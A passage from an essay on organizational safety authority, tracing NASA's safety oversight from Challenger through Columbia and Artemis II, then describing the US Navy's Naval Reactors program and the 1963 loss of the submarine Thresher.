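On this account, Thiokol's engineers were in a weak position on the night of the teleconference partly because they had agreed to fly with erosion many times before. The account also implies that better incentives might not have saved Challenger, because the people deciding had underestimated the risk, as decision-makers had before the Apollo 1 fire.

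Schedule pressure probably helped their estimates drift. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, thought that engineers often could not work fast enough to meet the original strict criteria and stay on the launch schedule. He wrote that people then found reasonable-sounding arguments for changing the criteria "so that flights may still be certified in time." Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal launch constraint on the joints in 1985 and then regularly waived it. Vaughan may well be right that nobody consciously sacrificed safety to stay on schedule, but an official who was not responsible for the launch schedule would have had less reason to keep signing those waivers.

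### A new office with the old funding

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with "direct authority" throughout NASA, enough staff to use it, and independence from the programs. NASA created a safety office in July 1986 and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it as an associate administrator, reporting to the head of the agency. But safety staff at the field centers still worked for the center directors, and Rodney had no direct authority over them.

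Rodney also did not control most of the funding for the centers' safety organizations. *Space Program Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, calculated that these organizations had a combined budget of about $124 million that year. More than 90% of it came from the projects they checked or from the headquarters offices supervising those projects. At Marshall, those sources provided $12.3 million of the $13.4 million budget. Johnson Space Center's safety director told Rodney that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity," and that the arrangement was the same as before Challenger.

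The auditors found no case in which this funding had made safety work less effective. But officials at Johnson told them that the space station project had "significantly underfunded" safety and then refused to pay more. Safety managers at Goddard Space Flight Center had no complaints. They thought that project managers, being responsible for safety, should pay for it.

GAO recommended that Rodney's office control the budget for checking project managers' work, which was about 1% of what NASA spent on research and development. NASA refused, arguing that project managers would feel less responsible for safety if someone else paid for it, and that the office would need many more staff. The first argument is serious, because a manager who can leave safety to another department may stop thinking about it. But managers would still have controlled the much larger sums paid to contractors to build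 safe hardware. GAO eventually closed both recommendations as "not implemented."

GAO summarized the Rogers Commission's view that NASA before 1986 "did not have an independent and effective safety organization." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later quoted this as GAO's own finding, which was actually milder. The problem GAO found persisted. In 2001 NASA's inspector general reported that the shuttle program was still funding the Johnson division that oversaw shuttle safety, according to SpaceNews (2001). The division had 22 civil servants and 120 contract staff.

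### From oversight to insight

In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. Until then government inspectors had checked much of the work, which NASA called "oversight." Under the new contract the company checked its own work and NASA reviewed the company's processes and performance data, which it called "insight." NASA hoped to simplify a complicated set of contracts and free its engineers for research.

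The change cut the number of mandatory government inspections by more than half. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and NASA came to depend on the contractor to find problems as well as fix them. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo 1 fire, reviewed the contract in November 1996 and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify accepting more risk.

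The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that safety practices on the shop floor were still effective. The problem was at higher levels of management, where one division chief at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters on safety, so he had to independently assess his own activities.

The program also listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about 77%. Some waivers were unavoidable because NASA could not redesign or replace the part. But more than a third of all the waivers had gone ten years without review.

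### Foam and the space station schedule

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris, but debris hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, on every flight. Over 113 missions, engineers and managers came to see these strikes mainly as damage to repair between flights. The largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front struts joining the orbiter to the tank. The ramp lost foam on roughly one flight in ten.

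In October 2002 a piece of the foam ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. After each earlier loss that it noticed, NASA had declared an "in-flight anomaly," which meant that someone had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. The specialists who studied launch photographs recommended doing so again. Instead, the board that decided, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, told the tank project to find the cause. The deadline was after the next launch, and it later slipped until after the following one. In effect, the program had waived the requirement to deal with the foam before flying, without a formal waiver.

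The readiness review for the next flight, by Endeavour, was a chance to object. The tank's project manager argued that the foam had never caused serious damage and that the ramp's design had not changed, although the design had changed. NASA's headquarters safety office supplied an estimate that the ramp had a 99% chance of keeping its foam, but the calculation left out several known losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this "a sleight-of-hand effort." The head of the office did question the tank project's reasoning. After discussion, the participants changed the description of the foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk" and approved the launch.

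The shuttle program was under heavy schedule pressure. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would launch a key section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. By the summer of 2002, meeting that date meant flying ten missions in less than 16 months. More than half the slides in the program managers' monthly briefings to NASA's administrator dealt with how many spare days remained in the schedule. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Treating the foam as an anomaly could have delayed Endeavour, which had to bring a station crew home before the crew exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit.

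Senior managers denied that there was undue schedule pressure, but many of their staff said there was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with the staff, but concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence managers' decisions."

### Three requests for pictures

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, on a flight unrelated to the station. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of foam from the ramp struck its left wing. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting military pictures of the wing in orbit.

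Two more requests followed on January 21, one from a manager at United Space Alliance and the other from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer helping to lead the team assessing the damage. On January 22 Hale phoned a Defense Department representative, who began looking into what was available. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ordered the effort stopped.

Rocha had sent the request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought the engineers wanted the pictures but did not need them. To get the pictures, the engineers had to show a "mandatory" need for them, but they needed the pictures to show that the wing was in danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof," much as Marshall had done with Thiokol.

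The engineers instead relied on a computer model designed for much smaller debris. The piece that hit Columbia was 400 times larger than the objects in the model's database. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage. On January 24 a manager summarized their work for Ham's team without showing their charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no threat to the flight, and nobody asked a technical question.

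Ham was also responsible for preparing the next mission, and most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. In an e-mail to Dittemore, she called the argument for launching Endeavour "lousy," but she worried about whether it could justify the next launch, not about what it meant for Columbia.

Safety staff attended the meetings but mostly kept quiet. One of them raised the need for pictures with the head of safety at headquarters, who deferred to the shuttle program. On January 29 NASA accepted a Defense Department offer to take pictures, but only at low priority, and no one took any. Three days later hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

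Pictures might not have changed the outcome. The board judged that a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early in the flight, though it would have meant launching another crew on a shuttle with the same foam problem.

### Technical authority or a third key

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board decided that another safety office like Rodney's would not be enough. It recommended a technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would control the shuttle's requirements and waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each launch was ready. Under this arrangement, Dittemore could not have downgraded the foam loss on Atlantis.

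The board reasoned in part that people responsible for cost and schedule will be sensitive to them, however conscientious they are. It also pointed to two Navy submarine programs and to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies rockets for the Air Force and is free of cost and schedule pressure. Launches that the corporation checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This difference suggests that independent checks help, but the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as how much the customers were willing to spend.

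In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation had suggested a simpler arrangement, which divided the approval of each flight into three "keys." NASA and its contractor would hold one each, and an independent safety organization would hold the third, so it could block any launch. The board considered this proposal imperfect but agreed that someone independent should be able to stop a launch or step in during a flight.

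The holder of a third key to launch has to refuse at the end, when the rocket is ready and a delay costs the most, and may have only the program's own analysis to go on. The headquarters safety office already signed the certificate of readiness for each shuttle flight, and it still supported the case for flying despite the foam loss. A technical authority can act much earlier, while a problem is still cheap to fix. But it can also misjudge a risk even when the schedule isn't a factor, as some of the engineers who first accepted O-ring erosion did.

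According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan strongly influenced the board's view of how NASA had gone wrong and wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents. The board's agreement with her theory is therefore not independent support for it.

### What NASA built

The board required NASA to have a detailed plan for reorganizing before it flew again, but not to finish the reorganization by then. According to SpaceNews, Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who had led the board, told Congress that the structure mattered because NASA should not "rely upon the intervention of management" to catch a problem once cost and schedule pressures returned. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, complained that NASA's first ideas for a new organization fell well short.

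In 2003 NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers could run their own tests and analyses. It then created an Independent Technical Authority under the chief engineer, who gave senior engineers personal "warrants" to set and waive the requirements for particular systems. This was fairly close to what the board had wanted. But shortly before the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, some of the people reviewing NASA's preparations wrote that leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before launch and had "missed opportunities" to fix the way the organization behaved, according to SpaceRef.

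Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, NASA dropped the warrants and by 2007 had moved technical authority into the regular engineering, safety and medical organizations at its field centers. This brought decisions closer to the people who knew the hardware. It also gave a larger role to center directors, who depend on the big programs to keep their centers busy.

NASA still uses this arrangement. The administrator delegates authority to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief medical officer, who delegate it to the centers.

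| Power | Shuttle program, 2003 | The board's proposal | NASA now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing technical requirements | The program | Technical authority | Technical authorities |
| Granting waivers | The program | Technical authority only | Usually whoever set the requirement |
| Funding the checkers | Mostly the program | Headquarters | Sources outside the program |
| Settling disputes | Program and senior managers | Not specified | The administrator, in the end |

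Griffin settled a dispute of this kind in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching Discovery because foam might come off another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged, and that a delay would increase schedule pressure later. Both men accepted the decision because the station offered shelter, and Discovery returned safely. Unlike with Challenger and Columbia, NASA's leaders had heard the objection from the people responsible for making it, but Griffin, who made the final decision, was still responsible for the schedule.

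### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar choice after Artemis I returned from the Moon in late 2022. The heat shield on its Orion capsule consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually during reentry. AmericaSpace's *Artemis II Orion Heatshield Update* (2024) describes how charred material instead broke off in about 100 places. The next flight, Artemis II, was due to carry four astronauts.

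The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also described unexpected melting in the bolts that join the capsule to its service module. According to David, a Space.com columnist, the inspector general recommended that, before launching a crew, NASA understand why the heat shield had lost material. An inspector general can't stop a launch, but NASA did investigate at length.

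Engineers tested Avcoat with lasers, in wind tunnels and in jets of extremely hot gas. They concluded that the material was not porous enough, so gas had built up inside and cracked it. More porous areas of the returned shield had not lost char in the same way, which was good evidence for this conclusion, as National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explained. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center and an independent review team both agreed about the cause, TechSpot reported.

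By then NASA had few options, because it had installed the Artemis II shield before Artemis I flew, and replacing it would have taken at least 18 months, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. In late 2024 a NASA official told scientists that the administrator would make the final decision, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Identifies Root Cause of Orion Heat Shield Char Loss*. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to avoid the swings in temperature and pressure that had contributed to the damage.

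Amit Kshatriya, a senior exploration official, contrasted this with Challenger and Columbia, saying NASA no longer assumed that a critical part that behaved unexpectedly was still within its margin of safety. The comparison is mostly fair. NASA treated the damage as a problem it had to explain before flying, paid for new tests and changed the flight in response. Nobody had done as much about O-ring erosion or the foam on Columbia's tank before those accidents.

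Outsiders found it harder to check the decision because NASA published the independent team's report with large parts blacked out. Several experienced engineers remained unconvinced. On January 8, 2026, Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, invited some of the critics to headquarters. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, written by one of those critics, says that Isaacman began by declaring the decision to fly final and that the critic had no chance to present his own case. According to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, Paul Hill, who led the independent team, defended NASA, saying his team was convinced the tests had reproduced the conditions of reentry.

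The Artemis II crew flew around the Moon and landed safely in April 2026. One safe landing provides little evidence about the risk. NASA has ordered a different heat shield for later missions.

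## Naval Reactors

At Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the reactors on US warships, a single director is responsible for design, construction, training, operation and safety, as well as for budgets and delivery dates. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the office as one of its Navy examples, although it wanted NASA to put someone with no responsibility for cost or schedule in charge of technical requirements.

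By July 2003, the program had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident, even though this arrangement looks the riskiest in terms of schedule pressure. Differences between the director's job and a shuttle manager's partly explain this record, though the reactors themselves also contributed to it.

### One director in two departments

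Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, set up the program in 1948 to put reactors in submarines. The Navy would own the ships, but the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, was in charge of reactor research. Rickover took a post in each organization and ran the work from both. (After Congress broke up the commission, its share of the program eventually went to the Energy Department.)

Rickover explained the reasoning in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), his testimony to a House subcommittee eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. He thought the program would have failed if one person had been responsible for reactors in the Navy and another in the commission, or if separate admirals had handled research, construction, training and repair. When responsibility is shared, he said, "no one is responsible." His office approved components such as valves, trained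 the sailors who operated them and was told when they leaked.

The best outside description of the office comes from NASA, which began comparing its safety practices with the Navy's in August 2002, before the loss of Columbia, and published its findings on Naval Reactors in July 2003 (NASA, 2003). The NASA team learned most of what it reported at a few meetings with Naval Reactors staff, and a Naval Reactors official verified the text. The report is therefore a better guide to how the program is supposed to work than to how it works when something goes wrong.

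Naval Reactors had a small headquarters of about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 people in field offices. Together they were responsible for 103 reactors. Two government-owned laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, New York, employed about 5,500 people who worked only on naval reactors. Twenty-five section heads at headquarters reported directly to the director. Every manager had technical training, including the one who handled public communications.

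### Executive Order 12344

Rickover ran the program until 1982, when he was 82. The Navy secretary removed Rickover, according to the submarine captain Edward Beach in his foreword to Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990). On February 1, 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982) to preserve what Rickover had built.

Section 1 defines a single program with one unit in the Energy Department and one in the Navy. Section 2 puts one person in charge of both. That person may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. NASA's administrator, who settles similar disputes, does not need an engineering background.

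Under Section 3 of the order, the secretaries of energy and the Navy appoint the director, with the president's approval, for a term of eight years. NASA called this the longest chartered tenure in the military. The two secretaries can end the term early or extend it only if both agree, so a Navy secretary unhappy about a late submarine can't fire the director alone. This protection is limited because both secretaries work for the same president and the order does not require them to give a reason for firing the director.

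Under section 4, a naval officer who becomes director is nominated for four-star admiral. At that rank, the director can argue with fleet commanders as an equal and has few promotions left to seek. A civilian director's pay is set at appointment.

Sections 5, 7 and 8 list the director's duties in each department. These run from research and design through construction, testing, operating procedures and overhaul to disposal of the reactor, and include direct supervision of the two laboratories. The director is also responsible for reactor safety, including "prescribing and enforcing standards" to protect workers, crews and the public. The director must concur in the selection and assignment of the people who supervise, operate or maintain naval reactors.

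Under sections 6 and 9, the director reports to the energy secretary through an assistant secretary, and in the Navy to the chief of naval operations, but may go directly to either department's secretary. Officials in between who disagree with a warning therefore cannot stop it from reaching the secretary.

A president can normally revoke an earlier president's executive order. Congress prevented this in 1984 by providing that this order would stay in force "until changed by law." In 1999 Congress moved the Energy Department's half of the program into the new National Nuclear Security Administration, which also runs the nuclear weapons complex. The 1984 provision was placed in title 50 of the U.S. Code, on war and national defense. In December 2025 Congress put the same sentence in title 10, on the armed forces, as section 6102, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The new location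 did not change the director's powers.

Measured against the five powers that make up safety authority, the result is extremely concentrated.

| Power | Who uses it day to day | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Headquarters engineers, with the laboratories | The director |
| Waiving them | Headquarters engineers, rarely | The director |
| Verifying compliance | Field offices, auditors and examiners | The director |
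| Stopping work | Field representatives, test engineers and crews | The director |
| Budgets and careers | The director | Congress for the money, the two secretaries for the director's own job |

### How a requirement changes

Under the procedure that NASA described, engineers at Bettis who want to change a valve specification, for example, write a recommendation without first finding out what headquarters wants to hear. If anyone at the laboratory disagrees, the recommendation must include the objection and explain why the laboratory did not accept it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the engineers must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. Copies of the recommendation then go to headquarters and everyone else with an interest, including people at the rival laboratory.

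At headquarters, one "cognizant engineer" is responsible for the valve. This engineer collects comments, decides on an answer and drafts a letter. The draft goes to everyone who must agree to it, perhaps the specialists in fluid systems and materials and the project officer for the ships concerned. Each of them must be satisfied that the change is right in their own field and makes sense overall. Anyone who receives a copy can argue that someone else should review it too.

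The director receives a pink copy of each letter and can put any letter on hold, a practice Rickover started in July 1949. If the reviewers cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director hears both sides and either decides or asks for more analysis. Headquarters expects the laboratory to object again if headquarters' reply is technically wrong.

This process requires a lot of paperwork, and in 2003 Naval Reactors did not allow anyone to take an action by e-mail. The benefit is that people have to write down their reasons before the decision. Rickover believed that "nothing so sharpens the thought process as writing down one's arguments." Before the Apollo 1 fire and during Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers relied instead on spoken agreements and summaries.

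The procedure works only if people are willing to object. Headquarters staff wear civilian clothes to make it easier for an ensign who knows about metals to argue with a captain who doesn't. If nobody objects, managers are supposed to look for weak points themselves. Since 1996, Knolls has taught a three-hour seminar on the Challenger accident, based partly on Diane Vaughan's book. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003, three and a half months after the Columbia accident.

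Naval Reactors grants very few waivers. It tries to write requirements that its contractors can meet and then insists that they meet them. The shuttle program, by contrast, often wrote what NASA called "requirement goals," knowing that some hardware would fall short and that the program manager would sign a waiver. This helps explain why the shuttle had so many waivers.

When a contractor makes a good case for an exception, Naval Reactors usually concludes that the requirement was too narrow and rewrites it. This is tidier than granting a waiver, but not necessarily safer. Richard Feynman's complaint about the shuttle was that people kept finding reasonable arguments for changing the criteria. The safety of a rewritten requirement depends largely on whether the people reviewing the new wording are free to reject it.

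### A safety section without a veto

One of the 25 sections at headquarters handles reactor safety and analysis. It analyzes possible accidents, follows the rules for civilian reactors, and reviews other sections' proposals but cannot block them. Its objections carry the same weight as those from the materials section, and disputes over them go to the director in the same way.

Admiral Skip Bowman, the director at the time, defended this arrangement after the Columbia accident in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003), his testimony to the House Science Committee. He recalled telling an audience at a military equal-opportunity institute that he planned to put them out of their jobs, because a good organization shouldn't need specialists to remind managers to do what is right. He called this "mainstreaming" and wanted the same for safety. The engineer responsible for a pump's requirements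 is also responsible for its safety, and can't leave another department to find the dangers after the design is finished.

NASA had made a similar argument in 1990, when it refused to let its safety office control the money for checking projects. The argument is more convincing at Naval Reactors because engineers there stay responsible for their work for so long. Most of the headquarters staff arrived straight from college, and Bowman's section heads had spent an average of more than 25 years in the program. A junior engineer who works on a component may well be responsible for it years later, when it is at sea. In the earlier model's terms, that engineer bears a large share of the loss from a failure.

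The contractors that run the laboratories also have less to lose from delay, because they earn a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing early. Shipbuilding contracts, however, do reward speed. Bowman testified that his engineers first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. If none did, the program asked for more time or money. Congress usually grants these requests, which makes the rule easier to follow.

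Besides relying on mainstreaming, Bowman used the safety section to verify that the rest of the organization was not "normalizing" threats. The section's head had no equipment to deliver and so had less reason to trade safety for cost. But this verification was not fully independent, because the section answered to the same director as the project officers.

### Inspectors and operators

Naval Reactors keeps a field office of about 70 people at each laboratory and one of six to 20 people at each shipyard that does nuclear work. The shipyard staff show up unannounced on any shift and can stop an unsafe operation. If a member of the field staff shuts down a training reactor, the director has to agree before it restarts. The heads of the field offices speak privately with the director at least every two weeks. In Rickover's day, when people in the yards called them "Rickover's spies," they wrote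 to him weekly, for his eyes only.

Shipyards test new reactors under safeguards that the Apollo 1 test lacked. A group with one member each from the yard, the design laboratory, the crew and Naval Reactors must agree unanimously on the procedures, and any of these organizations can halt an operation that looks unsafe. Before the reactor first starts up, a headquarters team examines the crew, and the director personally gives permission.

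Rickover considered the selection and training of operators at least as important as any other part of the program. By 1979, each operator trained for about a year before joining a ship, first studying theory for six months and then training on a working reactor on land. Most operators must requalify every two years. Once a year, an examining board spends two or three days aboard each ship, giving the whole engineering department a written examination, interviewing some of its members and watching them respond to simulated emergencies. The board applies the director's standards but reports to the ship's commanders as well as to Naval Reactors.

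Rickover also interviewed every officer who applied, and his successors have continued the practice. Rickover argued that good grades could not show whether someone would run a reactor responsibly under difficult conditions at sea. Beach, who admired much of what Rickover achieved, thought the interviews were really about dominance. His foreword to Duncan's history describes their "invective, unfairness, and personal destructiveness." Beach also wrote that Rickover seldom mentioned nuclear engineering and that the candidates Rickover rejected were as good as those he took.

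### The steam pipes on Nautilus

In September 1954 the Navy was preparing Nautilus, the world's first nuclear submarine, for sea at the Electric Boat shipyard in Groton, Connecticut. A 1.5-inch steam pipe burst during a routine test at the dock. The Defense Department announced the failure on September 18 and stressed that the pipe had nothing to do with the nuclear plant.

The specification called for seamless pipe, but the pipe that burst had a welded seam, which made it weaker. Electric Boat had mixed the two kinds in its warehouses and then installed both in Nautilus and in Seawolf, the second nuclear submarine, according to Time's *Armed Forces*. The yard could easily replace one burst pipe, but nobody knew which of the others were welded. One of the original crew, whose recollections appear on the U.S. Navy's history site, said there was no way to find out without destroying the pipe.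 So workers took the engine room apart and replaced all of its piping.

The Navy went ahead with the commissioning ceremony on September 30. Five days later Rear Admiral B. E. Manseau, acting chief of the Bureau of Ships, announced that Nautilus would not be ready for at least three months, according to a newspaper report reprinted in theleansubmariner's *What's that hissing sound* (2024). The submarine was ready to leave for its first sea trials on January 17, 1955 (photograph caption in Hewlett and Duncan's *Nuclear Navy*, 1974), four months after the Navy announced the burst pipe.

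The Navy went back to the specification, although it might have been cheaper to test the remaining pipes under pressure and keep the ones that held. A poor weld can pass a test and fail later, and the crew of a submerged submarine cannot escape the steam. NASA's Marshall center later faced a similar choice over the shuttle's eroding O-rings and kept flying.

Rickover told Congress in 1979 that the person in charge must "brutally make needed changes despite significant costs and schedule delays." Many program managers would agree in principle, but Rickover was able to act on it in 1954, partly because he had so much to lose from an accident. He had many enemies in the Navy, and Beach thought that even a small accident would have set back the whole project and given them an excuse to get rid of him. He also meant to stay for decades, so he could not leave a bad pipe for a successor to find.

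A delay threatened Rickover less than it would have threatened most officers. In 1953 the Navy had passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate then held up the Navy's entire list of promotions to admiral until the Navy secretary, Robert Anderson, ordered a special selection board, which followed its instructions and selected him. After that, nobody in the Navy could easily remove him over a late submarine. It probably also helped that a land-based version of the reactor had been running in Idaho since 1953, so answering the main technical question no longer depended on getting Nautilus to sea.

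Rickover sometimes chose the less cautious option. The Idaho reactor originally had so many automatic safety devices that it kept shutting itself down, and he had some of them disabled. An independent safety office might have objected, perhaps wrongly. Rickover could weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of unnecessary shutdowns because he was responsible for both the reactor's safety and its usefulness.

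### The record

In May 1979, Rickover reported more than 1,800 reactor-years without an accident. By July 2003 the total had passed 5,400, and the Navy's nuclear ships had traveled 128 million miles. The record covers only reactor accidents, so it excludes the 1963 sinking of the submarine Thresher, which killed everyone aboard.

This is much stronger evidence than Apollo's 11 crewed flights, but it does not prove that the risk is negligible. If reactor accidents happened at an average rate of one every 1,800 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 5,400. With 103 reactors in operation, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 17 years. The record makes a higher rate unlikely, but it does not show whether the program is fairly safe or extremely safe.

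More frequent events give a better idea of how carefully people work. The total radiation received by crews and shipyard workers in 1978 was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, even though the number of nuclear ships had nearly doubled. GAO, Congress's auditor, read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports filed at nine land-based reactors since they began operating. It found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes in training. The program was evidently recording very small problems, as it tells its staff to do.

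Reactor design also contributed to the safety record, because naval reactors are more forgiving machines than the space shuttle was. They tend to regulate themselves, have large safety margins and give operators time to respond. In Charles Perrow's terms, the designers removed much of the tight coupling. They also limited alarms to those that need a response. Naval plants do not routinely run with unaddressed alarms, whereas at Three Mile Island more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident began, and about 100 more then went off. But the organization insisted on these designs, so the effects of organization and design are hard to separate.

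In the NASA comparison, Naval Reactors' formal structure was closer to the shuttle program's than to that of the Navy's separate program for keeping submarines watertight. Both Naval Reactors and the shuttle program settled technical disputes within their own chains of command, without needing an outsider's agreement. This similarity suggests that structure alone does not explain Naval Reactors' safety record.

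The important difference between Naval Reactors and the shuttle program is who leads decisions below the director. In the shuttle program, the program manager made the decision, and the engineering and safety directors could only advise or appeal. At Naval Reactors, the head of the relevant technical section takes the lead, and the project officer, who looks after cost and schedule, is one of several people who must agree. The technical and project sides share no superior below the director. A director with the required background can follow the engineering argument, and can serve for up to eight years, long enough to face the consequences of a bad decision.

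### The case against the model

Critics most often object that Naval Reactors regulates itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power reactors but not naval ones. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites, has no jurisdiction over naval reactors either. Most of the technical requirements are secret, so independent engineers cannot check them, and it isn't obvious who would notice if a director became complacent.

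Outsiders do review the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, examine each new class of reactor in detail. In the early 1990s, GAO spent 14 months reviewing environmental, health and safety practices at the program's laboratories and reactor sites, with unrestricted access to people and records. It counted 919 formal audits by the laboratories' field offices in three years and told Congress that it had "found no significant deficiencies." This is good evidence that the internal checks were real, at least on land. But neither GAO nor the advisory committee could have ordered a reactor to shut down.

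The arrangement may also have depended on Rickover himself. Beach called Congress "the real source of his power," and Rickover testified that the Navy and the Defense Department had never supported him as consistently as Congress had. He also got rid of potential successors as soon as he identified them, and grew more erratic with age. The eight-year term partly addresses these problems because it limits directors as well as protecting them. The record is also reassuring, since more than half of the 5,400 accident-free reactor-years came after Rickover left, judging by the number of reactors in operation.

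It is less clear whether anyone could build a second Naval Reactors. Hewlett and Duncan, who wrote a history of the program with full access to its files, tried to find out whether Rickover had a "magic formula" that others could use. They noted that neither he nor his staff had been able to define one. Rickover insisted that there wasn't one and that no single element would work without the rest. He told Congress about an admiral with serious engineering problems who asked for and received one of Rickover's procedures for spotting faulty equipment, but still had the problems.

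The accounts of open debate are also hard to reconcile with Rickover's reputation. Bowman testified in 2003 that nobody at headquarters feared reprisal for disagreeing. Beach, writing about Rickover's era, recalled "only one ultimate authority" and said that people who did not understand this were likely to lose their jobs. Both may be right about the director they had in mind. But the written dissents, pink copies and private letters all go to one person, the director, and they are useful only if that person wants to read bad news.

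The program's checks can also fail at lower levels. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors who trained reactor operators had been cheating on qualification exams. Naval Reactors relies on exams to judge whether its people understand their plants, so the cheating made some of that evidence unreliable. Interviews and live drills are worth using as well because they are harder to fake.

Finally, the model favors a narrow range of designs. Rickover chose ordinary water to cool his reactors because industry already knew how it behaved. The Navy tried liquid sodium in Seawolf but soon replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one. Rickover said he had reviewed many proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors, and that all of them sacrificed sound engineering. In one example he gave, removing 100 tons of shielding would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter but would expose its crew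 to ten times as much radiation.

He may have been right about all of those proposals, but he also controlled most of the money that could have funded work to prove him wrong. The program kept developing new designs and had produced 27 different plant designs by 2003. It improved a type of reactor that its engineers understood well, for a Navy that needed its ships to return safely. That approach would be much less suitable for a program meant to find out which of several untried designs could work.

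## The Navy's submarine safety program after the loss of Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Naval Reactors was responsible for the submarine's reactor, but not for most of the equipment that investigators came to suspect. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program for the parts that keep a submarine watertight and bring it back to the surface. SUBSAFE divides safety authority among three offices, whereas Naval Reactors gives nearly all of it to one director.

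### The last dive

Thresher was the first of a new class that could reportedly dive to 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for earlier submarines. It had just spent nine months at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for repairs and modifications. At 9:13 a.m. the crew told their escort ship by underwater telephone that they were having "minor difficulties" and were trying to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Five minutes later, Navy listening equipment picked up a noise that was probably the hull collapsing.

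The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) gives the official explanation. The court thought seawater had probably entered the engine room through an opening two to five inches wide, most likely a failed pipe or joint. An electrical fault then shut down the reactor, and Thresher lost propulsion. The ballast system pushed out water too slowly to offset serious flooding at that depth, and it probably froze as well. When the court had the same system tested on Tinosa, a sister ship, ice blocked and ruptured the strainers in the air lines in about 30 seconds.

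The crew had little time to stop flooding, according to the court's figures. At 700 feet, a two-inch hole lets in about 8 tons of water a minute and a four-inch hole about 32 tons, while Thresher could expel about 13.5 tons with its drain pump and compressed air. At greater depths, water enters faster and the air pushes out less. In a dockside drill less than two weeks before the dive, the crew had needed 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak.

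Bruce Rule, an acoustics expert who briefed the court, came to believe that the electrical failure happened first. According to this theory, set out in a letter on NavSource, the power supply to the reactor's coolant pumps was unstable for two minutes and then failed. The escort ship did not hear major flooding, according to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The analysis suggests that smaller leaks had made Thresher too heavy to keep from sinking without power. But the chart that Rule used is missing from the released records, so others cannot check his reading of it. In 2020 the U.S. Navy maintained that no later evidence had settled the cause.

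Both accounts end with a submarine that had lost propulsion and could not empty its ballast tanks.

### The limits of Rickover's authority

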